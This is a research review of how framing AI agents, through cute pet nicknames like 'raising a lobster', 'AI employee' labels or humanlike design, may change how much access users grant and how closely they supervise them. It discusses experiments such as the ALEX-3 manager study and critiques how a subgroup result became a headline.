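The ethologist Konrad Lorenz traced cuteness to the baby schema, infant-like features such as large eyes and a round head that make people want to care for whatever has them. Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues tested the idea in *The ‘Aww’ Factor* (2026) with pictures of 251 robots, of which each participant saw about 50. One group of 156 people rated how cute the robots were, and a separate group of 152 rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. The robots' average scores for cuteness and caretaking correlated at 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Robots that looked younger seemed cuter, but looking more human made no significant difference, which suggests that a cartoon animal can seem as cute as a more human-like character.

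In The Conversation in 2017, Lacey and Caudwell warned that a home robot that looks weak and needy seems to pose no threat, so its owner takes it into the family, feels in charge of it, and pays less attention to the personal data it collects. They noted that the makers of robots such as Jibo and Kuri had deliberately left out limbs, speech or movement. In 2019 they argued that cute home robots are a manipulative design. Perugia and colleagues list three worries: people may start using the robot on impulse without thinking about the terms of service, its big eyes often hide cameras, and its apparent helplessness gives users an illusion of control.

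The law scholar Ryan Calo issued a similar warning in June 2026. His *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute* describes the Familiar, a soft, furry, dog-sized robot that ambles from room to room and logs information about its owners. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) quotes his main complaint about technology in the home, that "someone else designed and controls it".

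If the argument applies to agents, users would grant them wider access at set-up and monitor less closely where the data goes afterwards. Looking weak would also be more misleading in an agent than in a robot, because a robot's lack of limbs limits what it can break, while an agent with a cartoon claw can still delete all of a user's email.

It is less clear that the lobster is cute in the required sense. A nickname has none of the baby-schema features that software can have. *Dark Patterns of Cuteness*, a chapter on children's learning apps, lists large-eyed avatars, childlike voices and a tilted head. Cuteness may also influence people mostly before they buy. Lacey and Caudwell themselves call its appeal short-lived. In experiments reviewed by Perugia and colleagues, cuteness made people keener to use robots for entertainment but not for financial advice.

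Users sometimes notice that a design is meant to influence their feelings, and resent it. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, surveyed 80 smartphone users and studied 11 of them more closely. The participants disliked messages that nagged them, tried to make them feel guilty or sounded like a worried parent. If an agent presented as a lobster complained of hunger whenever its owner withheld a permission, the owner might grant the permission or might uninstall the agent.

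### Play, effort and blame

People at play tend to assume that mistakes don't matter. If installing an agent feels like adopting a creature in a game, users may click through the permissions as they would a game's opening screens, and laugh at an odd action that ought to worry them. Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham (2024), in *When it's Cute but also Dark*, suggest that the cute look of the farming game FarmVille 3 may be an effective dark pattern, meaning a design that steers users towards what the provider wants. However, their evidence comes from the game's design rather than from players' behaviour.

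A playful description should widen the scope users give an agent, because few people read the small print of a toy. Its effect on oversight probably changes over time. A new owner may see nearly everything the agent does, because watching it is the fun. ZDNet's *The New Breed book review* describes how interest in a robot dog might fade: the owner plays fetch while it is new, then to show friends, then a few times out of boredom. A scheduled agent, unlike a game of fetch, keeps going after its owner loses interest. Some people may also limit the risk by giving the agent only a spare laptop and an empty account.

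Raising something takes work, and people tend to like what they have worked on. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had people assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets, and found that their labour made them value the results more. The effect held even for people with little interest in do-it-yourself, but faded when participants destroyed what they had built or failed to finish it.

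By analogy with the IKEA effect, someone who has spent three evenings writing an agent's instructions may overrate it, give it more to do, and hesitate to rein it in. But people can be fond of something they made without trusting it, and whoever wrote the instructions is well placed to notice when the agent ignores them. The IKEA effect therefore predicts that users will give an agent more to do after a successful set-up and no change after a failed one, but it doesn't predict how closely they will supervise it. Customers of the paid installers did none of the work, so they should show no such attachment.

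People who treat a machine as a creature with a will of its own can also blame it when something goes wrong. Behavioral Scientist's *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots* describes a family's robot vacuum cleaner, Felix, and its "latest misdeeds", such as getting caught in the holiday lights. The family jokingly blames Felix rather than whoever left the lights within reach.

An experiment that Lee and See discuss suggests why the joke could matter. Participants running a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or, in the other condition, to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to delegate when people knew they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that people feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility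 with a human partner. If a pet name makes an agent seem more like a partner, its user would feel less answerable for errors and check less. Researchers have since tested for this shift in accountability by changing only the words that describe an AI system. The effect on how much users let the agent do is harder to predict, because someone who expects to escape blame may not care much whether the agent does more or less.

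### Puppies and their owners

People expect a puppy to make mistakes, so they limit what it can reach, for example by putting their shoes away, and keep an eye on it. They do much the same with a toddler. If a playful or caring description of an agent creates the same expectation, users will probably give it fewer permissions and check it more often.

The same description could still attract more users, because something small and clumsy is less intimidating than a genius. Adoption and vigilance would then rise together, so a survey showing that more people installed agents because of the lobster joke would not be evidence that users were careless.

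The robot ethicist Kate Darling argues in her book *The New Breed* that people would be better prepared for the future if they thought about robots and AI like animals, Corbyn reports in *AI ethicist Kate Darling*. Animals have owners, and in many countries the owner of a dog that bites someone has to pay, even if the dog is wilful. A user who thought of an AI agent this way would have a reason to check its work, especially where it could hurt other people. Darling also wants to hold manufacturers to account. Times Higher Education's *The New Breed* quotes a passage in which she says "Don't blame the robots" and points to company decisions. That seems fair, but a user who thinks the manufacturer will answer for everything has no more reason to read the agent's log than a user who blames the agent itself.

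Caring for something is also different from checking its work, and the research on cuteness is mostly about caring. Perugia and colleagues asked people whether they would help or protect a robot. A user who feels protective of a lobster-themed agent might simply refuse to uninstall it. Perugia and colleagues also cite an experiment with a more encouraging result, in which looking at cute animal pictures made people more careful at tasks that need close attention. Reading a permission prompt needs close attention too, though the experiment did not involve supervising anything.

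A nurturing description may also lead users to start with strict limits and expect to give the agent more freedom later, much as someone training a dog expects to let it off the lead eventually. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the agent has improved. Users can "feed" an agent for six months without changing anything that affects its error rate. An agent's behaviour, unlike a dog's, can also change overnight when the underlying language model is updated.

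### An explanation that needs no lobster

The description may have no effect. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a rational worker, even with accurate beliefs about an AI, will sometimes delegate too much and check too little because they are bad at checking.

In their model the worker chooses *d*, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort spent on checking the result. Both lie between 0 and 1. The worker alone succeeds with probability *p*_w and the AI with probability *p*_a. Checking catches an AI error with probability φ(*s*), and the worker then redoes the task. The overall chance of success is:

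*p*(*d*, *s*) = (1 − *d*)*p*_w + *d*[*p*_a + (1 − *p*_a)φ(*s*)*p*_w]

The worker's payoff rises with success and falls with failure and with the effort spent working, checking and redoing. Each extra bit of checking catches fewer errors than the one before. For any given level of checking, the payoff is linear in *d*, so the best choice of *d* is at one of its two extremes. The worker therefore does the task alone, delegates it without checking, or delegates it and checks. A small change in ability can move someone directly from one of these options to another.

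In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. These values give the following results for a worker whose effort cost turns out to be 2.5.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
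|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task alone | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks well | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The bottom row requires someone good at spotting errors, with a score of 1 on the model's scale of checking skill. A worker who scores below about 0.18 loses more than they gain from even the first moment of checking, so they delegate without checking, and the employer is worse off than before the AI arrived.

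A more accurate AI can lower the success rate. Suppose a faster worker needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task but is just as bad at checking. When the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task alone and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for the worker, and the success rate drops to 70%.

In this model, a framing could matter by giving the worker a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 65% of the time but a flattering description convinces the fast worker that it is right 70% of the time, the worker delegates and the success rate falls to 65%. Huang and colleagues find more generally that overestimating the AI worsens over-delegation, while underestimating it leads to more manual work. The description would make no difference to a worker far from the switching point.

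Huang and colleagues also show how to feed real data into their model, using one clinician's readings of medical images. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14. A difference of two cases is very weak evidence, and Huang and colleagues do not present this as a test of their theory.

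The model is about employees, whose mistakes partly affect someone else. When the worker and the employer want the same thing, and the worker judges the AI correctly, access to it can't make the expected outcome worse. A home user who never checks an agent may therefore be taking a reasonable risk with their own mailbox. Not checking is harder to defend when other people could be harmed, as in the Australian gym case.

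This account explains much of what one might otherwise attribute to the lobster name. The craze brought in people who could not easily read an agent's log, so checking its work was hard for them whatever it was called. If Huang and colleagues' explanation is complete, changing the name without changing beliefs about accuracy should affect neither scope nor oversight.

### Choosing a different picture

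If descriptions do matter, designers could choose better ones. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, focus mainly on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to nonhuman things. They argue that chat windows encourage this habit by copying messaging apps, including the turn-taking and artificial pauses for "thinking". In January 2026, the notice that Claude could make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on its screen. Such designs emphasize what language models have in common with people and hide the differences, so users are less aware of the models' limits.

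One proposal is for interfaces that signal uncertainty and likely failures, and that show the data, labour and energy behind the system. One example puts a music generator inside a boombox so that people treat it as an object and not as a peer. Another, the Stochastic Parrot, is an AI device shaped like a feathered bird that perches on the user's shoulder. Its shape suggests imitation without understanding, so an animal image can be meant to lower trust as well as raise it.

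So and colleagues anticipate the objection that such designs would complicate things, add friction and reduce trust. They reply that friction can be useful, since showing people several responses instead of one can make them think harder and rely less on the AI. The harder problem is that metaphors are, as they say, "inherently partial," so every replacement will mislead people somewhere. Calling an agent a parrot suggests that it only talks, which is wrong for one that can spend money. Calling it a tool suggests that it does nothing until someone uses it. So and colleagues call their paper a design provocation, and they do not test whether people supervise an agent better when it is described as a parrot.

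### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows what effect each mechanism should have if it acts alone. Several could act on the same person. Effects could also differ between people: if a pet name made half its users careless and the other half careful, there might appear to be no effect on average.

| Mechanism | Granted scope | Exercised oversight | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
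| Complacency | No direct effect | Falls as the agent keeps working well and other tasks compete for attention | Busy users check as much after months of good service as at the start |
| Cuteness hides risk | Wider, mostly at set-up | Lower, especially over data | People give a cute agent and a plain one the same access |
| Play lowers the stakes | Wider, unless the user sets up a toy account | High while the agent is new, then low | Playful users read permissions as carefully as anyone |
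| Effort creates attachment | Wider after a successful set-up | Unclear: fondness lowers it, knowledge raises it | Users who receive a ready-trained agent grant just as much |
| The creature takes the blame | Unclear | Lower | Users feel as responsible for a "pet" as for a "program" |
| Owners expect mistakes | Narrower at first, wider as the "animal" grows up | Higher at first, then falling | Users miss as many early errors by a "pet" as by a "program" |
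| Owners answer for their animals | Narrower where other people could get hurt | Higher | A reminder of ownership changes nothing |
| Rational over-delegation | Depends on checking skill, effort and stakes | Depends on the same things | A new name changes behaviour while beliefs about accuracy stay the same |

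## Experiments that change only the words

If descriptions affect supervision, people should check the same work differently when its source is described differently. A few experiments have tested this by keeping an AI system or its output the same and changing only the description. One introduced an assistant as a toddler, the closest any has come to a nurturing frame. None let an agent act on participants' own files or accounts, so they didn't directly measure how much people would let an agent do unsupervised, and only one measured how well people checked the work.

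### An employee called ALEX-3

To measure checking, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, two-thirds of them directors or above. Among all those surveyed, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an accounts agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It can chase missing paperwork and schedule routine invoices by itself, but a human has to approve any payment before it is made.

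About a week later, the managers received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to find as many as they could. HR managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budget documents. The managers were randomly assigned to three groups, which differed only in what they were told about who wrote the documents. One group read that they had used an AI tool to produce them. Another read that the documents came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read much the same about Alex, a human.

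The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager found (recall) with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a document has ten errors and a manager flags eight passages, four of which are real errors. Precision is 50%, recall is 40%, and F1 is about 44 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the manager instead flags six passages and three are real errors, F1 is 37.5. A drop of seven points is therefore roughly the difference between finding four errors in ten and finding three.

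The managers also decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Nearly all said yes when nothing was at stake, so Wiles and colleagues asked again and tied the choice to reward tickets. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leaders.

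The table shows how each measure changed when the drafter was an AI employee rather than an AI tool.

| Measure | AI-tool average | Change, all managers | Change, firms without AI agents on the chart | Change, firms with AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score (0 to 100) | 48 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Planted errors found | 41% | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Asked for another review, with tickets at stake | 46% | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
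| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59 | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Across all managers, none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The large changes are all in the last column. Managers in that column started from an F1 score of 44, so a loss of seven points is a drop of about 16%. Half of them asked for another review when the drafter was a tool, so a rise of 22 points is an increase of 44%.

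The experiment's closest measure of granted scope was a question about how much authority a company should give an assistant like this one. About 42% of the AI-tool group favoured letting it make at least some decisions without a human. The share was 6 points higher among managers told about ALEX-3, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way. Listing ALEX-3 on an organisation chart made almost no difference. So the one group that checked ALEX-3's work less well did not want to give it noticeably more authority.

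### How far to trust the subgroup

The experiment's striking results all come from less than a quarter of the sample. Of the 1,261 managers surveyed, 857 returned for the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. If 23% of those 813 worked at firms with AI agents on the org chart, the subgroup has about 190 people, or about 60 for each description. The accuracy results are based on even fewer people, because 100 of the 813 have no accuracy score.

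The label's effect on F1 differed by 8.4 points between the two kinds of firm (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). Its effect on review requests differed by 25 points (8 to 42). The differences in responsibility were not significant at the 5% level. Significant estimates from small groups tend to be too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

The researchers registered the trial a few days before the managers began reviewing. The public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three descriptions, the outcomes and the characteristics used to balance the groups: field, how often managers review others' work, and whether they use AI daily. It does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is available only on request. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, Heil (2026) notes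 that the split by organisation chart was not the primary one in the pre-registration.

Wiles and colleagues had a reason to expect the split to matter. Calling software an employee may mean little in a company where nobody treats it as one, whereas a place on the org chart gives the label institutional credibility. They also asked about the charts before the experiment, so the label could not have influenced the answers. The same pattern did not appear when they split the sample by daily AI use, industry or firm size.

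Still, testing four different splits of a sample raises the odds of a chance finding. A crude correction multiplies each p-value by four. Going by the draft's standard errors, the result for review requests stays significant (0.004 becomes 0.016), but the one for accuracy doesn't (0.03 becomes about 0.12). This correction is probably too strict, because the other three splits were checks on the first, but it suggests that the rise in review requests is the more secure finding.

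Companies also weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts. Those that did were larger (31% had more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of the rest), and their managers were more junior and more enthusiastic about AI. If the effect is real, something else about these companies could explain why the label works there.

The descriptions also differ in more than job title. The AI-tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, long enough to earn some trust. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the same companies checked Alex's drafts at least as well as the tool's, so neither length of service nor the word "employee" probably explains the drop by itself. The drop seems to occur only when an AI is described as an employee.

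The average effect may be an underestimate, because a description is unlikely to influence people who did not take it in. Only 76% of the AI-tool group could correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, compared with 89% of the ALEX-3 group.

### Whose mistake it was

Wiles and colleagues provide the best evidence that a label can shift blame from the supervising person to the AI system, though that evidence is limited. At companies with AI agents on the org chart, managers who reviewed the tool's drafts kept 51 points of responsibility and gave the AI 19. Managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts kept about 9 fewer points and gave the AI about 8 more.

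Interviews suggest how people at work talk about an agent's mistakes. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager's company has an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" This resembles a family's joke about blaming its robot vacuum cleaner, but at work a person has to sign off the accounts. Another manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, but that the error was "not on you as a human".

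Managers may check an AI employee's work less than an AI tool's because they feel the work is "already not my job", as Wiles suggests. This explanation fits the results better than the more familiar one, over-trust, in which managers check less because they think an AI employee does better work. Wiles also suggests something like over-trust in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, saying that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. But over-trust should also have made managers more confident about signing off and less likely to want a second opinion. Their confidence did not detectably rise, and they asked for review much more often.

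Even so, the experiment cannot show that blaming the AI caused the weaker checking. The managers assigned responsibility after the review, so those who knew they had skimmed may then have blamed the AI more. The results by firm size also suggest that people can blame an AI more without checking it less. At companies with fewer than about 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label moved 5.5 points of responsibility onto the AI, but accuracy and review requests barely changed.

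The extra requests for review were also often justified, although Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describes them as "passing the buck" in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The average manager at these companies found well under half of the errors even when the drafter was a tool, so asking for another reviewer was often the right decision, and the one the tickets rewarded. The AI-employee label improved these decisions there, raising the share of managers who asked when they had done badly, or did not ask when they had done well, by about 17 points.

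Nobody reviewed the documents a second time, so it is unclear whether they ended up better or worse. A company can at least provide a second reviewer. Someone running an agent at home usually can't, unless they count the AI reviewer built into some permission settings, which they would also have to trust.

### How a subgroup became a headline

Most people who know of this experiment have probably heard a simpler version of its result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the researchers' Harvard Business Review article, states that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. (BCG, a consulting firm, employs all the researchers except Wiles.) The summary also reports the 9-point and 8-point shifts in accountability, but does not mention that any of these results depend on organisation charts. The article itself, by Kropp, Bedard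 and colleagues, opens with the same claims in general terms. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, repeats the 18% as a finding about people in general and concludes that a name matters "a lot".

The full sample is enough to reject a general drop of 18% in the share of errors found. Such a drop would have been about 7 points, but across all managers the AI-employee label changed the share by somewhere between −4 and +4 points.

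In the March draft, F1 fell by 16% in the subgroup and the share of errors found fell by about 19%. HRD gives 16% for the version published in July, and Heil gives 17% for the later version. The exact percentage matters less than the fact that all these figures describe the same minority of managers, as both HRD and Krass make clear.

Rogelberg also reports that managers assigned an AI employee were 7% more worried about AI replacing them. The March draft found no such effect in the experiment, but in the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs. That could be because of the description or because those companies are planning to replace people.

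The label did affect one attitude across the whole sample. In the AI-tool group, 58% of managers said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and the figure was 11 points higher among those who had just "managed" ALEX-3. That single session did not make the average manager a worse proofreader.

### The toddler and the professional

The ALEX-3 label makes software sound like a competent colleague, while a pet name does nearly the opposite. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested descriptions at both ends of this range by introducing the same chat assistant as a toddler, a student, a graduate or a professional. A human who didn't know which description the user had read secretly typed the replies, so the quality of the assistant did not depend on the label.

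In a study with 260 participants, people who used an assistant described as a "toddler" had the highest intention to adopt it afterward, with an average score of 4.42. Those who used one described as a "professional" averaged 3.35. A second study confirmed the pattern.

The usual explanation is expectation violation, meaning that people judge an experience partly by how it compares with what they expected. If the assistant deserves seven out of ten, someone who expected a three is delighted, while someone who expected a nine is disappointed by the same conversation. If users simply saw what the label told them to see, they should have preferred the assistant described as a professional.

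This applies naturally to the lobster. A user who believes they are raising a small creature expects little of it, so a tidy news briefing at nine in the morning impresses them. They may then keep the agent for longer and give it more to do. But the assistant in the experiment was a person who performed at a human level, and an agent that really is as clumsy as a toddler would not exceed the user's low expectations.

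In a third study, Khadpe and colleagues asked people which assistants they would like to try, and people preferred the ones described as more competent. A modest label therefore helps keep users but is less effective at attracting them. If the same holds for agents, the lobster's image as something small and trainable is a poor explanation for the queue in Shenzhen.

Khadpe and colleagues did not measure supervision. The assistant could only talk, so participants had no actions to approve or interrupt, and nobody planted errors for them to catch. Users with low expectations might relax after a pleasant surprise, or their expectations might persist and keep them watching. Someone who had expected a toddler might reasonably watch closely for the first week and then relax.

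### Reading about AI without using it

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a milder change of wording on more people. They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who scored at least 7 out of 9 on a comprehension test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about language models or about the recommendation systems behind services such as Netflix. Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, and the others got the same content in plain language. For example, the first version referred to how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the second to "the mechanisms behind them".

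Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will match doctors and teachers, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, as a check that one sitting could change anyone's mind.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Bayes factors suit this question because, unlike ordinary significance tests, they can provide evidence that there is no effect. If a reader initially thinks an effect and no effect are equally likely, a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect should leave them about 83% (5/6) confident that there is none.

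With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and was weakly in favour of an effect on the question about teachers. The articles about danger, by contrast, clearly changed opinions. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing.

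Human-like wording did not lead readers to assign more blame to the AI. This seems to count against an accountability shift, though the experiment was a weaker test of blame than of other opinions. Even the articles about danger did not change how much readers blamed users or developers, and the result for the AI was inconclusive. The results show that the experiment can detect changes in opinions about society and safety testing, but not in blame. Participants were also judging invented cases, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours, and had no responsibility of their own to pass on.

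Hou and colleagues report that two earlier experiments had similar results. Inie and colleagues (2024) compared human-like and plain descriptions of AI products and found that the wording did not affect trust overall. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) described AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable" and found no overall effect on how people judged it. Both left open the possibility that particular words matter for particular products, which is reasonable but makes the idea harder to disprove.

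In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) had people read short descriptions of an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and give it moral consideration, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening.

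A pet name hints at feelings, while "agent" and "full access" hint at autonomy. Going by these results, calling the same program a lobster may make people kinder to it without making them wary enough to check its permissions. However, the participants were reacting to an imaginary AI, and the descriptions changed what it could do or feel as well as what it was called. Someone who feels threatened by an imaginary AI might also still give a real one access to their mailbox.

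### Which of these a viral idiom resembles

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording had little effect on people who read it once. Wiles and colleagues found much the same for the average manager, who read one paragraph about ALEX-3 before proofreading. Effects were larger when something besides the wording reinforced the label. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, people actually used the assistant, and in the managers' experiment, the larger effects were among those whose employers already treated AI agents as staff.

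One explanation for the managers' behaviour is that the label reminds them of a routine. At a company where agents have job titles, people may have learnt to glance at an agent's output, pass it on, and assume that someone owns the result. The words "AI employee" would then prompt that routine. Managers elsewhere have no such routine, so the words would have no effect on them. On this view, the label could extend a careless habit to a new piece of work, but it would not suddenly make a careful person careless. It is also possible that the subgroup result is a fluke.

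People heard "raising a lobster" for weeks from friends, newspapers and their children, and many then installed the program and used it. No experiment here covers that kind of repetition, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that effects could build up with continued exposure. The idiom is closest to the "toddler" label in Khadpe and colleagues' study, because both are modest labels followed by use. That study provides evidence about whether people keep an assistant, but not about how they supervise it.

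The idiom also had institutional backing, since subsidy schemes and security advice used the nickname. But a place on an organisation chart gives an agent a role and a line of responsibility that other people recognise. The subsidy schemes did not do this, and the ministry's advice told people to restrict and supervise their agents themselves. A retired person running an agent on a laptop may joke that the lobster did it, but has no colleague to send the work to and will have to deal with the missing emails personally.

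The managers' experiment is therefore a better guide to the Chinese companies that call the same software a "digital employee". If one of these companies gives its agent a name, a manager and a place on the organization chart, its staff will be in much the same position as the managers who checked ALEX-3's work least well.

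## Experiments with cute, pet-like and humanlike designs

People who installed OpenClaw heard the word "lobster", saw a red cartoon, and gave their agent a name and a portrait during set-up. Researchers have tested cues like these by changing a machine's face, voice, name or role, and most measured the effect with a questionnaire or a small sum of money. Only one experiment, with a robot outside student housing, recorded whether people let a machine into a place it had no permission to enter.

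### Caring for a robot

The "toddler" label in Khadpe and colleagues' study made an assistant sound childlike but gave users nothing to look after. In *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction*, Kim, Park and Sundar (2013) had some participants help a robot. Sixty college students met Nao, a humanoid robot, for an eye examination. In one version, Nao played the ophthalmologist, examined the student's eyes and suggested how to improve their vision. In the other, the student played the ophthalmologist and helped Nao calibrate its eyes. The students then filled in a questionnaire.

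Students the robot had cared for thought better of it than students who had cared for it. The difference in trust seemed to come from perceived benefit, since students who felt they got more out of the relationship were more satisfied with the robot and trusted it more. According to Penn State's *Robot mom would beat robot butler in popularity contest*, the caregiving robot also had more social presence, meaning it came across more like a real person, and students who felt this rated it smarter and more human.

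This result is evidence against the idea that nurturing a machine makes people trust it, but the two roles also differed in how competent the robot seemed. People might trust a robot less when it needs its eyes adjusted because that suggests a fault, whereas examining someone else's eyes shows skill. The study also had no group in which neither side cared for the other, so the result could mean that receiving care raises trust, that giving it lowers trust, or both.

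A lobster owner is on both sides of this comparison, paying for the tokens and writing the instructions while the agent does the owner's chores. If benefit is what matters, the owner's trust should depend on how well the agent does those chores, and caring for it should make little difference. The students also had only one session, so they never saw the robot improve under their care, which is much of what owners are led to expect from "raising" an agent. They could only say whether they trusted Nao, because the experiment gave them nothing to entrust to it.

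### Round eyes and friendly chatbots

Baby-faced people tend to strike others as trustworthy. To test whether the same is true of robots, Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, projected eight faces onto the head of a Furhat robot, combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Each of 32 participants rated every face on statements such as "The robot is deceptive" and played a trust game with it. In this type of game, a player decides how many tokens to give a partner, the tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to return, so a player who gives more is relying on the partner to be fair.

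Round eyes increased the ratings and the number of tokens. On a seven-point scale, the round-eyed faces averaged about 4.3 and the narrow-eyed ones about 3.7. Large eyes made no overall difference, although they are central to the baby schema. The most trusted face had small, round eyes. Barrow and Moore may not have given large eyes a fair test, because participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance". The stakes were also low, since the prize was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers.

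A much larger experiment found that making a chatbot more humanlike had no overall effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with the same language model for four or five minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name and icon, varied its response speed, wrote warmly and casually with emojis, and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

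People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale and wrote more to it. But in a trust game where they could give the chatbot up to 100 points, they gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the humanlike version did not seem more competent or intelligent. This is stronger evidence than Hou and colleagues' similar result for humanlike wording, because these participants used the system and had something to lose.

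The effects on stated trust differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people say they trusted AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In Japan, the version with a human name and manner but no added warmth had the opposite effect. These estimates are rough because only about 100 people saw each version in each country. There are also 108 of them (six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons), of which about five would look significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory.

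These results also provide little evidence about China, where the lobster became popular. The researchers had planned to include it in an earlier survey stage of the project but could not use the model there.

Evidence on animal-shaped robots is even thinner. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies, some of which used animal-like robots. They could not determine which design features give people a false impression of what a robot is. The review covers how people perceived and responded to the robots, not what they let the robots do.

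### Calmer drivers and more forgiving customers

Giving a self-driving car a name and a voice affected people's behaviour, though it is debatable whether that behaviour shows trust. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with the name Iris and a woman's recorded voice. Towards the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in an almost unavoidable crash.

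The table compares the two self-driving cars. In the first three rows, zero is roughly the average for all drivers, including those in the ordinary car.

| Measure | Unnamed self-driving car | Iris | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 0.18 | 0.41 | No |
| Calmness in the crash (heart rate and visible startle) | −0.35 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Blame for the car and its makers | 0.47 | 0.11 | Yes |
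| Time spent looking away | 2.8% | 2.7% | No |

Waytz and colleagues conclude that human features increase trust, but this depends on counting calmness as trust. Their combined score for stated trust and calmness was significantly higher for Iris. When the two were analyzed separately, calmness differed significantly between the cars, but stated trust as a whole did not. The stated-trust questions included how willing people were to give up control to the car, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring granted scope.

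Calmness is also a doubtful measure of trust. People in the unnamed self-driving car said they trusted it more than people in the ordinary car trusted theirs, but they were no calmer when it crashed. Iris's voice may have been soothing. The experimenter read out most of Iris's lines in the unnamed car, so the two self-driving groups also heard different speakers.

Looking away from the road is a more direct measure of supervision, and the name and voice made no difference to it. But hardly anyone looked away during these short drives, so there was little room for a difference to appear. (General Motors paid for part of the research.)

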